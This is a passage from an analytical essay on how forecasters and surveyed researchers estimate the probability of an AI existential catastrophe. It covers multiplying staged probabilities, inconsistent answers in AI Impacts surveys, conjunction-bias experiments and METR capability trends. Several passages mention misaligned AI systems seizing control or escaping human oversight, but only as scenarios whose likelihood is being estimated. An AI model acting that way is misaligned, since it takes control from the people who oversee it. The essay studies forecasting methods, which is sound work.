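In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2025) objected that the four stories leave out some ways of surviving. For example, there might be many superhuman AI systems, most of them misaligned and none supervised by humans, that stop one another from seizing control. Cappelen and colleagues had classed stable conflict of this kind as a form of oversight. Dung replied that classifying it this way doesn't help if nobody considered the scenario when choosing the probability for oversight. Adding a category for all other ways of surviving has the same weakness, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't imagined.

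Dung therefore treats the product of the chances that each way of surviving fails as an upper bound on the risk. He treats an estimate like Carlsmith's, which can miss ways humanity could be destroyed, as a lower bound. He recommends making both estimates. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one is wrong. The test is most useful when one person makes both estimates for the same event. Carlsmith's 5% is above the blogger's 2.6%, but that mainly shows that the two disagree about AI.

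A product of probabilities is an upper bound on the risk if catastrophe requires every item on the list, and a lower bound if the items together guarantee catastrophe. The multiplication alone doesn't determine which kind of bound it is, since Carlsmith's premises can also be read as six ways of surviving, each of which works if its premise is false. The blogger's 2.6% is an upper bound on the risk from misalignment if something he didn't list might save humanity. It is also a lower bound on the total risk from AI, which includes his other 8%.

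Either bound holds only if the numbers in it are right. Leaving out ways of surviving makes the blogger's total too high, while not raising each chance of failure to account for the earlier failures makes it too low. The second error can be larger, in which case his "upper bound" is below the true risk.

In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted in principle that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, and were happy to add a fifth survival story, in which many AIs compete. But they doubted that they had overestimated the risk by much. In their analogy, someone guessing whether a friend will come to a party can list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and would be surprised if the friend stayed away for any other reason. However, hosts have learned from many earlier parties why guests stay away, and nobody has comparable experience with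 superhuman AI. If the moderate optimist also gives the fifth story a 50% chance, the risk halves to 3.1%, below the 5% that the philosophers had defended.

They also said their overall estimates fit well with surveys of people in the industry. Their five example estimates range from 0.01% to 66%, so almost any survey result would fit one of them.

### The same mistake in reverse

A long list of separate ways to die can raise an estimate, just as a long chain of steps lowers it. The dam example shows both errors for the same event. The town has a 6% chance of flooding without warning, of which 4.5% comes from a storm combined with jammed gates and failed sirens, and 1.5% from all other causes.

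One engineer adds three steps after the storm, the gates and the sirens: the crew can't free the gates in time, the water reaches the town, and nobody else raises the alarm. These are practically certain once the first three steps have happened, but 100% feels overconfident to her, so she gives each 80%. Her answer is 4.5% × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 2.3%. She has also forgotten the other causes.

A second engineer keeps the 4.5% but divides the other causes into ten, including an earthquake, a landslide and sabotage. Each should get 0.15% on average. Anything below 1% feels overconfident to him, so he gives each 1%, for a total of 4.5% + 10% = 14.5%. In log-odds, the first engineer is about 1.0 too low and the second about 1.0 too high. Both avoided probabilities near the ends of the scale, and longer lists could have moved their answers further.

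People rarely add up such a list for AI. More often they say there are many ways for things to go wrong and leave the total vague. Harms named several routes missing from the blogger's five stages, but gave them no probabilities: people using AI as a weapon, one rogue system in a world of mostly aligned ones, humans gradually losing out to AI competitors, and dangers nobody has thought of. If someone gave ten such routes an independent 5% chance each, the risk from those routes alone would be about 40%. The blogger gave all the other routes together 8%. Someone who would accept both figures does not yet have a stable opinion about the risk.

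Counting ways to die is the same calculation as multiplying conditions for survival, since surviving ten dangers means avoiding every one of them. Soares's argument that survival is conjunctive is therefore open to this error, and so is a forecast that divides the future into years. Cappelen and colleagues argue that oversight is unlikely to protect humanity for thousands of years because small risks accumulate. Over 3,000 years, an annual risk of 0.1% adds up to 95%, but an annual risk of 0.01% adds up to only 26%. Few people can tell those two annual risks apart by intuition.

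Failing to update can also exaggerate an accumulating risk. Suppose the annual risk is constant and equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%. The correct chance of destruction over 3,000 years is the average of 95% and 26%, about 60%. Applying the average annual risk of 0.055% to every year gives 81%, which is too high because it ignores the evidence that each century of survival provides for the lower annual risk.

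## Surveys in which the narrower catastrophe received the higher probability

When someone's overall estimate of AI risk is higher than the product of their estimates for each step, the error may be in the overall estimate. Surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, give some reason to distrust such estimates. The median respondent put the chance that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity at 5%. Other respondents, asked only about catastrophes of this kind in which people fail to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second outcome is one form of the first, so it can't be more likely.

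### The questions and the answers

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences or journals. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) describes the round held in summer 2022, when AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 researchers from two conferences and received 738 responses (17%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) analyses the 2023 round, which expanded to six venues and received 2,778 responses (15%). The 2022 questionnaire told people to expect about 15 minutes of questions and asked for their "current best guesses", so their answers were quick, direct judgments.

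Both questions concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause was "future AI advances" in the broad question and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the narrower one. In 2023 AI Impacts added a third version, which limited the broad question to the next 100 years. Each respondent received only one version, chosen at random.

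| Question | Year | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The probability that humanity is destroyed because people can't control AI systems should be no higher than the probability that AI advances destroy humanity for any reason, because the broader question includes the narrower one. It also covers other cases, such as a government using a perfectly obedient AI to kill or subjugate everyone else. The two probabilities could be equal if loss of control were the only danger.

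Taking medians can't give the narrower catastrophe the higher probability if every individual is consistent, although it did create several of the gaps in earlier sections. If each person's answer to the narrower question would be no higher than their answer to the broad one, then the group's median and mean for the narrower question can't be higher either. The reversal must therefore come from chance differences between the groups, from people understanding the questions differently, or from conflicting judgments.

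AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024. The creator of a Manifold prediction-market question about that round, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), was still waiting for the results in March 2026.

### Chance and round numbers

In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, called the 10% "weirdly more" than the 5%. She suggested that the difference might only be because different people answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

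People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more. In the 2023 round, according to the journal version of the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more to the broad question and 51% did to the narrower one. That four-point difference was enough to double the median, though a difference that size would arise by chance a little under one time in ten.

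The means don't have this problem. In 2022 the narrower question's mean was 4.8 points higher. Judging by the spread of answers Grace and colleagues report, random assignment alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 8% of the time. In 2023 the difference was 3.2 points, but the groups were much bigger, so chance would produce a difference at least that large only about 0.7% of the time. The 2023 result counts for more because the 2022 result had already raised the question.

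The fact that different people answered adds no further explanation, because random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, which the calculation already allows for. Dropout can't explain much in 2023 either, since 95% of respondents finished the survey that year.

The reversal is probably real but much smaller than it appears from the medians. In log-odds, the medians differ by 0.75, while the means differ by 0.33 in 2022 and 0.22 in 2023. Most of the difference seems to come from the more worried respondents. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points for the broad question and 29 for the narrower one. The lower end of each range must lie between zero and the median, so the top quarter of answers began between 19% and 24% for the broad question and at 29% or higher for the narrower one.

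### Other readings of the questions

Both questions name the same outcome, so the medians can't be explained by existential risk being a broader category than extinction. A reader who commented on the AI Impacts post had at first found the medians unsurprising for that reason.

Some respondents may have read the narrower question as conditional, which is harder to rule out. Someone reading fast might have taken it to mean "if people can't control advanced AI, how likely is it to end humanity?" A researcher who gives that a 20% chance, and loss of control a 50% chance, thinks the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening by that route. That researcher could consistently answer 20% to the narrower question and 15% to the broad one. AI Impacts tests its questions by having people talk through them aloud, which should catch some misreadings, but only a few respondents would need to read the question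 this way to move the mean by three points.

The third version of the question, which added a deadline, also describes a narrower event than the broad question. Its mean was 1.8 points lower, as it should be, though chance could easily account for that difference. Adding a cause raised the answers, as the invasion of Poland did for the forecasters in Istanbul. AI Impacts suggested the representativeness heuristic as an explanation. This is the habit of judging by resemblance, which may also explain the Linda answers. An AI that escapes human control is a more familiar picture of catastrophe than "AI advances".

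Even if this explanation is right, it doesn't show which answer was wrong. The mention of control may have made the catastrophe seem more likely than the evidence warrants. Or it may have reminded people of a danger they had overlooked when they read the broader, vaguer question, in which case the answers to that question were too low.

### Dividing 100% among five outcomes

Nearly everyone in the survey also answered a different kind of question, which allows a comparison within the same group of people. AI Impacts asked them to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

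In 2023 the mean probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 9%, well below the 14.4% to 19.4% that the same pool of people gave for extinction or disempowerment. If an AI catastrophe requires the machines that the "extremely bad" question assumed to exist, its figure should be at least as high as the others. Assuming that the machines exist can only raise the probability of such a catastrophe, and "extremely bad" should cover at least as much as extinction and permanent disempowerment.

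Some respondents may have been consistent, because they expected weaker AI to cause the catastrophe or thought of some forms of disempowerment as merely "on balance bad". But the format probably matters too, since people who must divide their probability among five outcomes have less left for the worst one than people who give a single estimate. Grace and colleagues considered the answers mostly consistent because the medians were all 5% or 10%. In 2022 the means were closer, at 14% for "extremely bad" and 15.7% for the broad question. The comparison doesn't show that 9% is more accurate than 16%.

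The same researchers' forecasts of AI progress changed by decades with the wording. They gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* by 2047, but put the even chance of machines fully automating every *occupation* at 2116, although an occupation seems to be little more than a collection of tasks. The even-chance date for the first milestone was 17 years away when the question asked for the year it would reach a given probability, and 34 years away when the question asked for its probability by a given year. Grace and colleagues conclude that if seemingly unimportant changes move answers this much, even the average of many answers is not an accurate guide.

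### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it surveyed the public for comparison with its tournament. It asked 912 college graduates to estimate, as percentages, the probability of human extinction by 2100 and of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then estimated each risk as a "1-in-X" chance.

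| Median estimate by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

AI's share of the total risk changed little between the two formats, from 40% in the first to 50% in the second. People seem to have had some idea of AI's share of the risk, but almost no idea how large the total risk was.

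Because the institute changed two things at once, the result doesn't show how much was due to the examples and how much to writing probabilities as odds. One person who discussed the result thought that a list of very rare events would lower people's estimates in any format. Another thought the odds format alone would lower them, because people mostly see odds used for lotteries and percentages for elections. Showing the same rare events as percentages, and more ordinary events as odds, would separate the two effects.

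The lower answers are not necessarily more accurate. One in 15 million is about 650 times lower than the 0.0043% that the tournament's superforecasters gave for extinction from natural disasters alone. The examples may have made people's answers too low, just as a percentage scale may have kept them too high. The institute's research director has said that nobody yet knows how to elicit good forecasts of very improbable events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

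Nobody has tried the odds format on AI researchers, so it is not known whether their estimates would change as much. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that they would. A researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001%, but felt obliged to enter a whole number, would put 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those answers also stood for minuscule chances. She also points out that the effect has appeared only once, and that respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. If encountering other rare risks lowered estimates, those people should have given lower ones.

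The first of these reasons holds only if each person has a real guess and then has trouble writing it down. The public's answers suggest otherwise, since their median for AI was 2% in one format and 1 in 30 million in the other. The last reason is weak because people who already consider a danger serious are more likely to spend time thinking about it. Still, a researcher who uses probabilities at work probably understands the difference between 5% and one in a million better than most graduates do. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected the effect to be smaller for experts and superforecasters. A critic replied that an effect of three orders of magnitude instead of six would still transform the estimates.

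### What this means for the gaps

None of the respondents in these surveys multiplied probabilities, but their answers still conflicted. The answers depended on whether the question named a cause, how many outcomes it listed and how people had to write the number. Overall judgments are therefore not a neutral standard for deciding that a multiplied estimate is too low. They also depend heavily on who is answering. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about the risk, using an adapted version of the broad question with ranges to choose from. The median answer was between 40% and 60%.

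Carlsmith's reviewers and Good Judgment's superforecasters may not have made the same mistakes. They had read a long report on the subject and worked through its premises before giving a total, whereas only about a tenth of the AI researchers said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Naming loss of control also raised the probability by only 0.2 to 0.3 in log-odds, which would account for at most about two-fifths of Kokotajlo's gap and a fifth of the superforecasters' gap in May 2023.

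Bates's survey is the closest match. His respondents were also volunteers giving direct percentages, and his question named out-of-control AGI as the cause. But the gap between their direct estimates and the products of their own step-by-step estimates, 2.55 in log-odds, is far too large to be explained by naming a cause. The percentage scale could explain more of it. Someone reluctant to write anything below 1% can't easily state a one-in-a-million risk directly, but reaches it by answering 10% to each of six steps.

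## Evidence that could tell the two biases apart

The surveys showed that overall judgments are unreliable, but nobody knows the right answers to the questions they asked. In laboratory experiments, researchers can use questions whose answers they can calculate. Enough time has also passed to check a few staged forecasts, and Carlsmith's first premise looks much closer to being met than it did in 2021.

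### Judging several events at once

In Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between gambles on a single event and gambles on a series of events. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes some of the bets. One was on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, which has a 50% chance. Most people preferred to bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time, which has a 48% chance. Most people also preferred the single draw to a bet on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance.

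So people overestimated the chance that all of several things would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the probability of a single step, here 90% or 10%, and adjust it too little. They found the same pattern in arithmetic. High-school students had five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × … × 8, and their median answer was 512. Students who saw the numbers in descending order gave a median answer of 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320.

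The bets show the direction of the error but little about its size, because their chances differ by only two percentage points. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny measured the size in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (2013). They had 29 students in Basel watch marbles drawn from five boxes, then estimate the chance of drawing a particular kind of marble from one box, or particular kinds from two boxes at once. Accurate answers improved the students' chance of a bonus. On average, their estimates were 3 or 4 percentage points too high for one box and 17 or 18 points too high for two. About half the time, they rated a pair of draws as more likely than one of the draws in it. Seeing more marbles helped them rank the pairs but did not reduce the overestimation.

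Most of the students with consistent answers seemed to average the two probabilities, with more weight on the lower one. Nilsson and colleagues tested a version that gives the lower probability a weight of 80%. Someone who combines a 20% chance and a 50% chance this way gets 26%, when the right answer is 10%. The error is 1.15 in log-odds, which is larger than Kokotajlo's gap.

A second experiment, with 41 students, is closer to what Carlsmith's reviewers did. Half the students could see their own estimates for the single boxes while they judged the pairs. That half overestimated the pairs by about 8 points, compared with 20 for the others. Writing down the steps first seems to improve an overall judgment, even if nobody multiplies them. The reviewers had done this, but most people who answer surveys about AI risk have not.

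An average can't be lower than its lowest component, so a person who averaged the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises would never give a total below the lowest of them. Kokotajlo's total of 65% is below his lowest step, 75%, so he wasn't averaging. Bates suspected his respondents of something similar, saying that people expect a chain with one unlikely step to still be fairly likely. His data could test this, because if he was right, many respondents' direct estimates should be higher than their own lowest step.

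Draws of marbles from separate boxes are independent, so nobody can fail to update on an earlier one. This gives the marble experiments a large advantage over AI forecasts, because they isolate the error in combining probabilities. They leave out the failure to update, which worried Yudkowsky most. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom (1981) also used unique events, some of them causally linked, and concluded that people use different strategies for different conjunctions.

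The direction of the error also depends on how the catastrophe comes about. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people are too optimistic about plans because every stage must succeed, and underestimate the danger of complex systems, such as nuclear reactors, because these can fail if any essential component does. Overall judgments of an AI catastrophe should therefore be too high if it needs six things to happen, but too low if, as Soares argued, any of many failures is enough.

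The same paper also contains some evidence of the opposite bias, in which people rate likely steps too low. For 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, one group gave values that they thought had a 90% or a 10% chance of exceeding the truth. A second group saw these values and stated the odds that each was too high or too low. If neither group had been biased, the second group would have given odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, but their median was 3 to 1, or 75%. Compared with the true quantities, the first group was too confident and the second not confident enough, so the right figure was between 75% and 90%.

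### When splitting a question helps

Both biases therefore appear in experiments, and the practical question is which causes larger errors. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) compared direct estimates with multiplied ones, though for quantities rather than probabilities. MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through the University of Oregon's student newspaper and randomly assigned them to estimate either the quantities directly or components that were then combined. The errors below are ratios, so an error of 2 means that an answer was typically twice or half the correct figure.

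| Quantity | Correct answer | Error, direct | Error, from components |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
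| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting the question improved estimates for five of the six large numbers and made them worse for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly 20-fold improvement for the large numbers, but they subtracted one error ratio from the other to get that figure. Dividing the ratios gives a typical improvement of about fourfold. For the small numbers, the typical error grew by about half.

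They had expected this pattern. In their view, splitting a question works if the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts are not in the same direction. The question about Argentine immigrants failed the second condition, because people disagreed about each part as widely as they did about the total. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, repeats the warning about shared errors and describes multiplication as especially sensitive to them. A checklist in *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (2016) reports that decomposition reduced error by an average of 35% over nine comparisons, but such an average can include cases where decomposition made estimates much worse.

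It's hard to say which row of the table AI risk resembles without already having a rough idea of how large the risk is. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to overestimate very small numbers, as they underestimate very large ones, but didn't test any. Their example was the one-in-100-million chance of dying from botulism in a given year. If the risk from AI is one in a million, a direct answer of 5% is a huge overestimate and splitting the question should help. If the risk is 10% or 30%, it is a number of ordinary size, and splitting the question may do harm.

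To get around this, MacGregor and Armstrong suggest trying both methods on a small group and keeping the direct answers if they vary less than the recombined ones. Bates collected both kinds of answer from the same people, so his survey would allow this comparison. But low variation doesn't prove that the answers are accurate, because a whole group can make the same mistake.

Researchers can repeat such experiments cheaply with language models. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to estimate the key events behind an outcome and combine them, "considering how probabilities compound". In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), one AI agent splits a question into between one and five smaller ones, other agents forecast those without knowing the main question, and the results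 feed into a final forecast. But both prompts let the model choose the number of parts. It might choose more parts for harder questions, so comparing forecasts with few and many parts wouldn't isolate the effect of adding steps. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) analyses the number of parts, but for forecasts that average over possible conditions, whereas the multiple-stage fallacy concerns chains of multiplied steps.

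### Silver's forecast for Trump

In August 2015, Silver made the forecast that prompted Yudkowsky's post. He listed six stages that Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him about a 50% chance at each. Multiplying these gives 1.6%, and Silver published 2%. By March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but Yudkowsky pointed out that prediction markets put Trump's chance at 74%. That could mean, for example, about 90% for winning enough delegates and 80% for surviving the convention. Trump went on to win the nomination.

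The difference between 25% and 74% is 2.1 in log-odds. It is better evidence than the final result because it concerns a conditional probability, the part of the method that Yudkowsky distrusted. But it probably overstates Silver's mistake. By March, traders knew how large Trump's victories had been and which rivals had dropped out. In August, Silver had to average over every way Trump might pass four stages, including barely passing them, which would have left him weak, so the best possible estimate then could have been well below 74%.

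Correcting the last two stages to a combined 74% would have raised the forecast only from 1.6% to 4.6%. To reach 20%, the first four stages would also have needed to average 72% each. If the right figure in August was as high as 20%, most of the error was in the early stages.

Silver's direct judgment was also low. About six months before he accepted that Trump would win, he put the odds at "higher than 0 but (considerably) less than 20 percent", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. He may still have been thinking of the result of his earlier multiplication, so this isn't an independent estimate. But it makes it harder to blame the whole mistake on multiplication, as does the fact that many people who never multiplied anything also expected Trump to lose.

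Yudkowsky discussed Silver's forecast because it was failing, which is another reason that one case is weak evidence. Even if forecasters published 100 staged estimates of 2% and every one was correct, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of the events would happen, and a critic looking for a failure would find it. If Silver's forecast had been picked at random, Trump's victory would have favoured a rival estimate of 15% over the 1.6% by a factor of about nine. Because it was picked for failing, the factor should be much smaller.

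Low forecasts also fail visibly only when they are too low. When an event given a 2% chance doesn't happen, nobody can tell whether the right figure was 2%, 10% or one in a million. Long chains usually give low numbers, so any collection of their famous failures will consist of underestimates, even if overestimates are just as common.

A fair test would need a list of staged forecasts made before anyone knew the results. The sales estimates that Kaufman mentioned come closest, and by his account they do well, but they rest on far more data than any forecast of AI catastrophe. No similar record seems to exist for one-off political or technological events, though it would not have to be huge. If 100 independent events were each given a 2% probability, the chance of six or more happening would be less than 2% if the forecasts were right, and 94% if the true probability of each event was 10%.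 The same list would also show when staged forecasts are too high, as when project plans give every stage a 95% chance of success but most of the projects miss their deadlines.

### Carlsmith's premises since 2021

Carlsmith's chain hasn't reached its end, but its first step has become much easier to judge. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's original results, the time horizon doubled about every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated those results in November 2026 with tasks that take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

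Models did less well where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But the newest models had improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations.

The exact figures are open to dispute. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that a plausible error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon measured at 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's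 data on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 and 41 times as long as those from the internal data.

These objections matter a great deal for predictions about next year, but less for Carlsmith's premise, which allows until 2070. The premise doesn't require AI to be good at everything. A system qualifies if it beats the best humans at some work that brings real power, can plan, and understands what power would do for it. METR's tasks bear on the first two conditions but hardly on the third. Still, with more than forty years left, his 65% estimate now looks much too low, and an estimate above 90% is easier to defend.

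New evidence also bears on incentives, the second premise. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A company that can speed up its research this much has an obvious reason to build more capable agents, and so do its competitors.

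Granting a premise means replacing its probability with 100% and leaving the rest alone:

| | Original product | Premise 1 granted | Premises 1 and 2 granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 5.1% | 7.9% | 9.9% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 57% | 63% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.52% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| Garfinkel | 0.41% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Superforecasters' medians, May 2023 | 0.21% | 0.26% | 0.29% |

The last column is close to two of the overall judgments that exceeded their products. Kokotajlo's was 65%, and Garfinkel had expected "a couple percent". Perhaps both were imagining worlds where people build powerful AI agents, and forgot to allow for the chance that people don't. That would make their overall judgments too high for the question on the form, but about right for the world as it now looks. But two cases can easily match by accident, and Kokotajlo himself blamed the multiple-stage fallacy.

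If the first premise had a 65% chance and came true, the product would rise by about half even if the original estimates were unbiased, so the higher products don't show that the original ones were biased. A change in the estimates for the later premises would be better evidence of bias. Forecasters were supposed to make those estimates assuming the first premise was true, so learning that it is true should not change them. In the dam example, an engineer who wrongly used the general 30% chance of the sirens failing will raise it to 45% after seeing the gates jam, while one who had already allowed for jammed gates will keep the same estimate.

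Early arrival of powerful AI would complicate this test. Suppose a forecaster puts the later risk at 20% if powerful AI arrives before 2030 and 10% if it arrives after that, and thinks there is a one in five chance that it arrives early. The forecaster's estimate of the risk, given that powerful AI arrives, is then 12%. If it arrives in 2027, that estimate should rise to 20%, even though the forecaster made no mistake. Anyone looking for the bias would have to ask beforehand for probabilities by arrival date.

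The little evidence that exists is mixed. Carlsmith said in 2022 that he had mainly raised his probabilities for premises two to five, as someone might after conditioning too weakly, but the first premise was still far from settled. By contrast, between September 2022 and May 2023, the product of the superforecasters' first three medians rose from 29% to 42%, while the product of their last three fell from 3.1% to 0.5%. New participants and the use of medians may explain some of this, but if progress in AI had shown forecasters that their later steps were too low, the second product would have risen. None of the twelve reviewers seems to have published a second set of six probabilities, so nobody can yet check whether they raised the later premises or only the early ones, though asking them again would take little effort.

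### An experiment that could separate them

A researcher could test both biases by randomly assigning people a list of three steps or six. Everyone would give a direct probability for a precisely defined event before seeing any steps or anyone else's estimate. The six-step list would split each of the three steps in two, so that both lists describe the same event and have the same correct product. Carlsmith's short and long versions don't meet this condition, because the short one drops the requirement for strong incentives.

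It might seem that a lower product in the six-step group would prove that long chains understate risk. The model by Zhu and colleagues, in which people hedge every probability towards 50%, shows why it would not. With the same settings as before (N = 10 and β = 1) and a person whose underlying beliefs are correct, the averages are:

| Each of the six steps | Correct answer | Six-step product | Three-step product | Direct estimate |
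|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 33% | 44% | 53% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 9.6% |

In both rows, the six-step group gives the lowest estimate and the direct estimate is the highest. The six-step estimate is the least accurate in the first row and exactly right in the second. An experiment with questions only about AI catastrophe could not distinguish these two situations.

The researcher needs to be able to check the answers to most of the questions, so these should be about marbles or about events that will be settled within a few months. They should include likely and unlikely events, and some steps should share a hidden cause, as the gates and the sirens do, to measure how well people update. The AI question would be mixed in with these. If a person's six-step products are too low on the questions with known answers, there is some reason to raise that person's product for AI. If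 the person's direct estimates are too high on those questions, there is reason to lower the direct estimate for AI.

The researcher could also have some participants estimate individual steps without knowing the final question, a precaution borrowed from the 2026 forecasting agents. These participants couldn't work backwards from a total they already believed. They would still need to know which earlier steps to assume, though, and when the subject is AI, many would guess the final question.

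The number of people needed for the experiment depends on how much their estimates vary. If products within a group have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, detecting a difference of 0.7, which is about a doubling for small risks, would take roughly 130 people per group. Bates had 42 respondents in all. Comparing each person's product with their own direct estimate would remove some of the variation and might allow a smaller sample.

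Finally, participants would see both of their numbers and could change either one, or any of the steps. Kokotajlo trusted his higher total, the sceptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues lowered a direct forecast, and Garfinkel left his answers unchanged. MacGregor and Armstrong cite an earlier experiment in which people who had estimated a quantity in two ways mostly settled on a value between the two. People may choose a middle value just because it feels reasonable, so the researcher should record which steps they change and why, and use the resolved questions to check whether the revisions made their estimates more accurate.
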